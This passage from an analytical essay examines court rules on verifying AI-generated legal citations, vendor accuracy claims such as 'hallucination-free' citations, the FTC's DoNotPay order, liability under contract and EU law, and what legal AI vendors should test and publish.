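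Florida's rule is much more specific. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) amended Rule 2.515 so that anyone who signs a filing, whether a lawyer or a self-represented party, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The older part of the rule, on whether there are good grounds for the filing, applies only to the best of the signer's knowledge, but the new part has no such qualification. A careful lawyer misled by a database would therefore have made an untrue representation, although the court may decide not to impose a sanction. Possible sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

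The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) proposes a somewhat different rule. Signers would represent that they have reviewed the filing and "verified its accuracy", including that the citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A parallel change to the appellate rules would also cover citations to the case record. Courts would have to presume good faith and keep sanctions proportionate. Before striking a filing, dismissing a case or holding someone in contempt, they would have to try a lesser sanction or explain why it wouldn't be enough. The Supreme Court expected the changes to take effect on 1 October 2026 but could still alter them after public comments.

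A note to the Texas proposal excludes disputes about how to interpret or apply existing authorities. This protects honest argument, but a bad reading can be hard to distinguish from a fabricated holding. For example, Westlaw's tool cited *Robers* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held, and lawyers might disagree about which of the two that was.

Other American courts are also adopting verification rules. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that, from the start of 2027, the federal appeals court in Denver will require lawyers and unrepresented parties to certify that a human has verified all authorities and quotations. If they violate the rule, the court can treat the affected argument as waived or dismiss the appeal. Connecticut's state judges have adopted a similar requirement for AI-generated citations and evidence,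 according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

England relies mainly on existing professional duties. The Bar Council's *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence* (2025) leaves ultimate responsibility for all legal work with the barrister. In its interim report *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body on civil procedure, proposed no new rule for statements of case (the documents that set out each side's claims), as long as a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. The report also describes a stricter practice note from New South Wales, which requires lawyers who use AI for written submissions to confirm in the text that all authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant.

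The CCBE guide tells European lawyers to verify AI output "where the use case requires". A footnote allows unverified output only for certain tasks, such as those that carry no risk or whose recipient knows the output is unchecked and understands the danger. The second exception could suit a client who wants a quick first impression. It can't sensibly apply to a court filing, because a warning that the citations might be false would only leave the judge to check them.

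*KI in der juristischen Praxis* (Beer, 2026) is a two-page paper by the head of a private company, available on the German Federal Bar's website. It accompanies a podcast and, unlike the Florida rule, sets no professional standard. Beer points out that AI doesn't replace legal responsibility, and recommends checking and refining the results. He also suggests instructing the model not to use invented sources. This may do no harm, but a model can't reliably follow the instruction if it can't identify which of its citations are invented.

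The wording of these rules matters because invented authorities are only part of the problem:

| Rule or guidance | Does the source exist? | Was it in force? | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Yes | Not mentioned | Perhaps, under "accurately cited" |
| Texas proposal | Yes | Only under general accuracy | Fabricated quotations and holdings |
| New South Wales | Yes | Not mentioned | Must be accurate and relevant |
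| Opinion 512 | In proportion to the task | In proportion to the task | In proportion to the task |
| CCBE | Where the use requires it | Where the use requires it | Where the use requires it |

The specific rules seem designed to catch invented judgments. They could miss the error when a lawyer cites the 2024 text of section 574b for a tenant's email sent in 2025, because the provision exists and the quotation may be accurate. In a country that relies heavily on codes, the rule should explicitly require lawyers to check that the cited text applied on the relevant date. American courts would benefit from adding the same requirement.

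### Disclosing the use of AI

Some courts also ask lawyers to disclose whether they used AI. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires this disclosure on the first page of a brief. Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania asks lawyers to name the tool, explain how they used it, identify which parts of the document it generated and certify that every citation is accurate. Yeary (2026) describes a similar disclosure rule from Judge Broderick in New York.

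Disclosure can help a busy judge decide where to look first. The Civil Justice Council thinks disclosure might help especially with unrepresented litigants, though it reaches no firm view and recognises that people might ignore a requirement to disclose.

For lawyers, the arguments against disclosure are stronger. The Council expects that it will soon be hard to tell when someone has used AI, because so many legal products contain it. A rule would have to specify whether a spelling check or a Westlaw search counts as using AI, and the answers could lead to further questions and delay. The Texas court adds that accuracy matters whether or not a lawyer used AI. A notice on the first page also doesn't show whether the citations are correct, and careless lawyers are probably the most likely to forget to include it.

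Local rules that differ between courts also cause problems. In February 2026 the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida (2026) ordered lawyers and unrepresented parties to disclose on the face of a filing any use of generative AI. Three months later the state's Supreme Court called such orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork. It barred local courts from requiring AI disclosures or certifications and replaced those requirements with a statewide rule on authorities.

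Two other objections are less convincing. According to Reason (2026), a litigant argued that what appears to be the Colorado order intrudes on confidential work product and amounts to legislating from the bench, and the judge rejected both arguments. A certificate that someone has checked the citations reveals very little about strategy. A rule like Judge Arteaga's, which asks how the lawyer used the tool, could reveal more.

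In its final report, the Civil Justice Council recommended that witnesses of fact and experts declare to the court any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026). A witness statement should contain the witness's own account, and there is no database for checking whether a chatbot changed it. Legal authorities can be looked up, so it makes more sense for lawyers to certify that they have checked them than to disclose which tool they used.

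### Checking a judgment, a code article and a commentary

How carefully a lawyer should check a citation depends on how much rests on it. A lawyer doesn't need to verify a list of ideas used only to plan further research. Before filing a document or giving advice, the lawyer should open every cited source. For sources that decide the outcome, the lawyer should also read the relevant part in full and check for later changes and contrary authority. For an undisputed background point, reading the cited passage is usually enough.

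Checking a sample doesn't work for a finished brief. If one of 20 citations is false, a lawyer who checks five at random has a 25% chance of finding it. Software can help by looking up all 20 and comparing the quotations with the originals, which leaves the lawyer more time for reading.

| | Judgment | Code article | Commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Match the court, date and number, and the parties' names where courts use them | Open the official text at the exact paragraph and sentence | Open the cited edition and match the author and passage |
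| Date | Use a citator or search for later decisions | Find the version for the relevant date and any transitional rules | Look for amendments and judgments since that edition |
| Support | Make sure the court itself adopted the point | Read the exceptions, definitions and related articles | Separate the author's own view from views the author reports |
| If unavailable | Ask the court for a copy or leave it out | Look for an official archive of past versions | Cite the source actually read |

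Lawyers should have to check that a judgment's citation belongs to the case they name, as well as that it exists. The New Zealand Law Society's librarians sometimes find that a citation from an AI tool exists but belongs to a different case, even when one or both party names are right. In a common law country, the lawyer also needs to know whether the cited passage was part of the holding and whether the judgment binds the court. In Germany, it is often more useful to check whether later judgments agree with it, especially if the brief calls the point settled case law.

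When verifying a code article, lawyers should pay most attention to its date. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law, some involving a reform that made it easier to enforce a contract as agreed. Meta AI made high-confidence errors in 31.7% of the cases and often applied the pre-reform rules, while reporting an average confidence of 9.1 out of 10. ChatGPT made high-confidence errors in 6.7%. Lawyers should therefore check an article's version history even when the AI tool reports high confidence.

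Suppose a tool tells a Munich lawyer that a landlord can set off an old claim for a damaged floor against the deposit. It cites sections 548 and 215 of the Civil Code, the BGH's judgment of 10 July 2024 and a commentary on tenancy law. The lawyer first reads both sections and checks that the claim had not yet expired when set-off first became possible, as section 215 requires. The lawyer then has to read the judgment beyond the lower court's view that the landlord was too late, because the BGH rejected that view. The commentary may be genuine, but an edition that went to press before July 2024 can't take account of the judgment. If no later edition is available, the lawyer can still use it for the earlier debate, but not as evidence of the prevailing opinion today.

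## What vendors should have to test, disclose and answer for

A lawyer in Munich can see that a cited commentary is too old, but can't see how often the tool makes that mistake or which editions its database lacks. The vendor can find out both. So far, vendors have told customers about accuracy mostly through advertising.

### What "hallucination-free" covers

When LexisNexis opened Lexis+ AI to all its US customers in October 2023, it promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. The headline of LawNext's *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) extended that promise to the answers themselves, a much bigger claim.

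The company's own explanation is narrower. Wellen, in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, wrote that the promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Wellen, a LexisNexis vice president, added that no generative AI tool could deliver 100% accuracy and that users should always review a citation without a link. Read this way, the promise covers very little:

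| Problem in the answer | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A judgment that does not exist, with a link | Yes |
| A judgment that does not exist, without a link | No |
| A real judgment cited for something it does not say | No |
| A real section in an outdated version | No |
| A false statement with no citation | No |

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real Virginia case decided by a different judge. The answer was wrong, but because the case is real, the citation was still hallucination-free by the company's definition.

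Wellen was open about these limits, but also wrote that lawyers could rely on the linked sources "with confidence". A busy reader could easily take that as a promise about the answer.

LexisNexis has used several versions of the promise. *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024), a reworded copy of the post, calls the linked citations "verified and reliable". That sounds more modest but is harder to test, since a lookup can show that a citation exists but not that it is reliable. The British version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, promises only that all results have linked citations. Yet a LexisNexis sign-on page still advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" in 2026.

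Other vendors made broader claims. Casetext, which developed CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought the company, said in 2023 that the tool "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, who collected these statements, found no clear evidence from the vendors to support them.

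Thomson Reuters claims in *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom* that professional tools built on curated legal databases have an accuracy of "95%+", against 60–70% for public AI. It cites no study and doesn't define accuracy, so buyers can't tell whether the figure refers to citations or whole answers. If 95% of citations are correct and errors occur independently, an answer with 20 citations has a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong citation. If 95% of whole answers are correct, the chance is 5%.

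LexisNexis (2025) tells users to check every linked citation before using it in a filing or in advice to a client, and Thomson Reuters also tells lawyers to verify AI output. This is good advice, but it fits poorly with these companies' advertising, which invites lawyers to trust the links.

Contracts can shift even more of the risk to the customer. Vendors of business software commonly disclaim any warranty of accuracy and cap their total liability, often at about a year's fees. Suppose a small firm pays €3,000 a year for a tool, and a wrong answer causes its client to lose a €50,000 claim. Under such a cap, the firm could recover at most €3,000 from the vendor, even if it proved the vendor was at fault.

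### Whether vendors should have duties of their own

The best argument for vendor duties is that the vendor controls the index. If the index lacks the current text of section 574b of the German Civil Code, the vendor can fix the problem for every customer with one correction. Otherwise, each lawyer has to discover the gap separately.

A vendor can also measure error rates that no single customer can. A lawyer who checks 20 randomly chosen citations and finds no mistake can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 14%:

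1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Estimating a rate of around 3% to within one percentage point requires checking about 1,100 citations. A vendor can do that before a major release, while a small firm would need years.

Coverage gaps are even harder for a customer to find. A lawyer who opens every cited source will catch a misapplied judgment, but won't notice that the tool never searched Bavarian state law.

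Vendors have a good argument against having to pay for every wrong answer. Their customers are professionals who have to check citations anyway, and who know the facts and dates of the case, which the vendor usually doesn't. But the customers' expertise is a poor reason to withhold information, because legal training doesn't help anyone guess what is in a closed database.

Printed commentaries never came with error rates either, but reviewers and rival authors can criticise them in public because each commentary has a named author and a dated edition, and every reader sees the same text. An AI tool writes a new answer each time, and usually only one customer reads it.

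Another objection is that products change weekly, so a published error rate may describe a version that is no longer available. Vendors can solve most of this problem by dating each figure and rerunning a fixed set of questions after important changes. Software can check whether the cited sections exist and were in force, leaving lawyers to read a sample and check whether the sections support the answers. A bigger problem is that developers may tune a product to questions they already know, so an outside body should keep some of the questions secret.

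Cost is the strongest objection, especially for small countries. Suppose a proper test of one country's law costs €100,000 a year. That is €2 per subscriber if the vendor has 50,000 subscribers there, but €200 if it has only 500, in which case it might leave the market. Lawyers in a country like Luxembourg might then turn to a general chatbot with no legal database, which is probably worse. Liability has a similar effect, because a vendor has to insure against claims or raise its prices.

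A sensible rule would apply the cheap duties to every vendor and make the expensive ones depend on market size. Every vendor can list what is in its index. A vendor with few customers in Luxembourg could be allowed to skip the full test, provided it tells those customers that it has not tested the product on Luxembourg law.

### Misleading advertising and DoNotPay

DoNotPay sold consumers a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed at the level of a human lawyer and had hired no attorneys to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features.

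Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order bars it from making performance claims about its services without "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests, studies or other expert evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. DoNotPay must also keep any results that contradict its advertising.

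The order binds only DoNotPay, but it rests on the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which applies much more widely. By the order's standard, a company that advertises "95%+" accuracy should have on file the test that produced the number. LexisNexis could probably substantiate "hallucination-free linked legal citations" if the phrase is read narrowly. The dispute would then be about how lawyers understand it, and the LawNext headline is some evidence that informed readers took it more broadly.

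Two advocacy groups wanted the FTC's order on DoNotPay to go further. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for clear disclaimers about inaccurate legal advice and a detailed explanation of how the AI works. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for audits before release and throughout the product's life. The FTC declined these requests in its replies (*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, 2025) because the company would already need evidence before making a claim.

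This leaves a gap, since a vendor that makes no claims about accuracy needs no evidence. Ferguson, one of the commissioners, pointed out that DoNotPay's customers had probably relied on inadequate contracts and ineffective filings. A bad filing does customers the same harm whether or not the vendor advertised accuracy.

The EU's Directive 2006/114/EC also protects traders, including law firms, from misleading advertising, and it allows courts to require an advertiser to prove its factual claims. A German firm, or more likely one of the vendor's competitors, could use such rules to challenge an unexplained accuracy figure.

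### Contract and negligence

A law firm's claim against a vendor normally starts with the contract, so the contract's description of the product matters a lot. The BGH held in 2006 that a contract for using software over the internet is mainly a rental contract (XII ZR 120/04). A subscriber can therefore pay less while the software is defective, much as a tenant can reduce the rent. A missing amendment would probably be a defect if the vendor promised the complete, current Civil Code, but a single wrong answer probably wouldn't be if the contract warns that wrong answers occur.

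Some countries enforce liability caps more readily than others. American courts generally enforce them between businesses. English law requires a cap in a supplier's standard terms to be reasonable. German courts generally don't allow standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence, even between businesses. No contract under German law can exclude liability for intentional harm in advance.

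The lawyer's client usually has no contract with the vendor, and negligence law seldom covers a purely financial loss. In England, the client would have to show that the vendor assumed responsibility towards them, which a clear disclaimer usually prevents. Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code protects health and property, among other things, but not wealth as such. The client will therefore normally sue the lawyer, who can try to recover the money from the vendor, up to any valid cap. Most of the loss stays with the lawyer or the lawyer's insurer, even if a gap in the tool's index caused it.

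### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) may not solve this problem, even though it makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. Its recitals treat software as a product even when customers use it through the cloud. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the version now in force, applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved it a day earlier. A tool already on sale by then stays under the old rules, probably until the vendor modifies it substantially.

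The new rules will rarely help the victim of a wrong legal answer. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. The rules exclude property used only for professional purposes and any data that the owner uses professionally. According to the recitals, a purely financial loss does not trigger liability by itself.

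| Result of a wrong answer | Claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A lawyer pays a fine | No, the loss is purely financial |
| A company loses a lawsuit | No, and a company can't claim anyway |
| A tenant loses a deposit | No, the loss is purely financial |
| A tenant develops medically recognised depression after losing a home | Possibly |

Even the tenant with depression would face a serious obstacle, because the recitals also state that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old rules in 2021, when it held that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product (C-65/20). The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured.

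An AI tool's answer is information too, but defective software produced it, and courts will have to decide which fact matters more. The argument for liability seems stronger than it was for the newspaper, because the Directive expressly covers AI systems and a faulty search is a fault in how the software works.

If a claim qualifies under the Directive, the vendor can't exclude liability by contract. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the vendor fails to comply, though the vendor can rebut that presumption. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the vendor's liability, and a lawyer who failed to check the answer may count as a third party. But most losses from bad legal research are financial, so national contract and negligence law will still govern them.

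### Tools for lawyers and tools for courts under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats the same research tool differently depending on whom the vendor intends it for. Under Annex III, point 8(a), AI systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts, are "high-risk". So are similar tools for alternative dispute resolution. Vendors can sell high-risk systems but have to meet extra requirements.

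Tools for lawyers fall outside this category because parties and their lawyers do not act on behalf of a court, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. A court-appointed expert may act on the court's behalf, but an expert hired by one side does not.

For courts, the draft distinguishes between finding sources and drawing conclusions from them. A keyword search is generally not high-risk. A system that reads the facts of a case and suggests relevant precedents probably is, and a judge's review of its output doesn't change the purpose that puts it in this category. The draft is less clear about summaries. One paragraph lists identifying the relevant legal aspects and summarising the text as an example of interpretation, but a later one exempts a public case law database that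 summarises decisions and search results, on the ground that these are narrow procedural tasks.

A tool that a Munich judge uses to check whether a landlord can set off an old claim would probably be high-risk, but a product that gives the same answer to the lawyer arguing the case could fall outside that category. The difference exists because a judge's decision is binding, unlike a lawyer's advice, though wrong advice may never reach a judge.

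The high-risk classification matters to lawyers because Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires vendors of such systems to declare in the instructions how accurate they are and which metrics were used. Lawyers need the same information, and might get it indirectly if a vendor sells one product to both courts and law firms.

Vendors may not be able to avoid the high-risk category just by adding a sentence to their terms of service. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that widely marketed general-purpose AI has high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them in all its documents. The firm mentions legal research among the uses that such providers advertise. A vendor that markets a research tool to "legal professionals" would be wise to specify whether that includes judges.

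These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. According to the regulation's recitals, delays to technical standards and national procedures had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The recitals also call for proportionate treatment of smaller companies, which is a version of the argument about small markets.

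### What a vendor should publish

Existing law mostly controls what vendors claim, so a duty to measure and publish errors would need new rules. Bar associations could recommend a standard form in the meantime, and large law firms could insist on it in their contracts. For German tenancy law, a completed form might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | November 2026, current version, 600 questions |
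| Statutes | Civil Code in all versions since 2002; no state law |
| Judgments | Published BGH decisions to 1 December 2026; few from local courts |
| Commentaries | Four, with edition and closing date |
| Wrong section or paragraph | 1.5% of statute citations |
| Wrong version | 4% of statute citations |
| Judgment does not support the statement | 6% of judgment citations |
| At least one of these errors | 22% of answers |
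| Tool declined to answer | 9% of questions |

Vendors should report a separate error rate for each type of source, because an average can hide the worst problem. In the Japanese bar exam study, the combined error rate of 22% would have hidden the large gap between laws and precedents. Vendors should also report separate rates for each country, since good results on US law are little help to a lawyer in Munich.

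Vendors should report the share of questions a tool declines alongside its error rates, because a tool can avoid most errors by refusing most questions. Declining is still the right response when the index doesn't contain the answer. If the collection starts in 2002 and the question concerns events in 1999, the tool should state that it lacks the text from that year. It should also distinguish between finding no rule and not having searched the relevant material.

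#### Showing the passage and reporting errors

A tool should show the passage it relies on beside each statement. LexisNexis' *Fact-checking AI* describes how users can open each cited case or statute from the answer. That is useful, but a lawyer who opens a 40-page judgment still has to find the right paragraph. The system has usually retrieved the passage already, so displaying it should take little extra work. For a judgment, the tool should also mark whether the passage gives the court's own view or an argument the court rejected, though software will sometimes get this wrong.

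Vendors should notify customers about errors they discover later. If a vendor learns that its index missed an amendment for three months, only the vendor can search its records for answers that relied on the old section and warn the people who received them. The questions may contain client secrets, but software can match section numbers without anyone reading the questions. Requiring such a notice would not be unusual, since DoNotPay had to email its former subscribers about the settlement.

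#### Access for outside testers

Published figures deserve more trust if outsiders can repeat the test. Magesh and colleagues note that legal AI products have far more restrictive terms of use than AI systems in other fields. Vendors should allow a limited number of automated queries for research and give up any right to block publication of the results. They could reasonably ask to see the findings a few weeks before publication so they can point out marking errors.

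#### What a vendor should pay for

Vendors should be fully liable for false statements that customers can't check. If a vendor says its index is current to 1 December and it isn't, capping its liability at one year's fees seems unjustified. The same applies if the vendor knows about a serious error and doesn't warn anyone. A reasonable cap is easier to defend for an ordinary wrong answer, because the lawyer could have checked it against the source.

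Vendors might respond by disclosing less, so the basic disclosures would have to be compulsory. Vendors should not be liable for an honest estimate that later proves somewhat wrong.

### Priorities for code-based systems

For tools that work mainly from codes, the most important disclosure is the list of index dates and coverage. The rate of invented sections is a poor substitute because it doesn't count cases where the tool relies on the wrong version of a real section. Vendors need the same records to run the index, so the list is also the easiest disclosure to make and is realistic even for a small market like Luxembourg.

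The vendor should give the validity dates of each cited section in the answer itself, because few lawyers will consult a separate list while working. It should also name the commentaries it leaves out, including those of rival publishers, so that customers can judge what its "prevailing opinion" is based on. If a product is built mainly on American case law, the vendor should probably first test whether judgments support the statements they are cited for.

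A German landlord's lawyer might ask in February 2025 whether a tenant can object by email to the termination of a lease. If the tool answers no, a note that its text of section 574b was current only through 2024 would be more useful than an average error rate.
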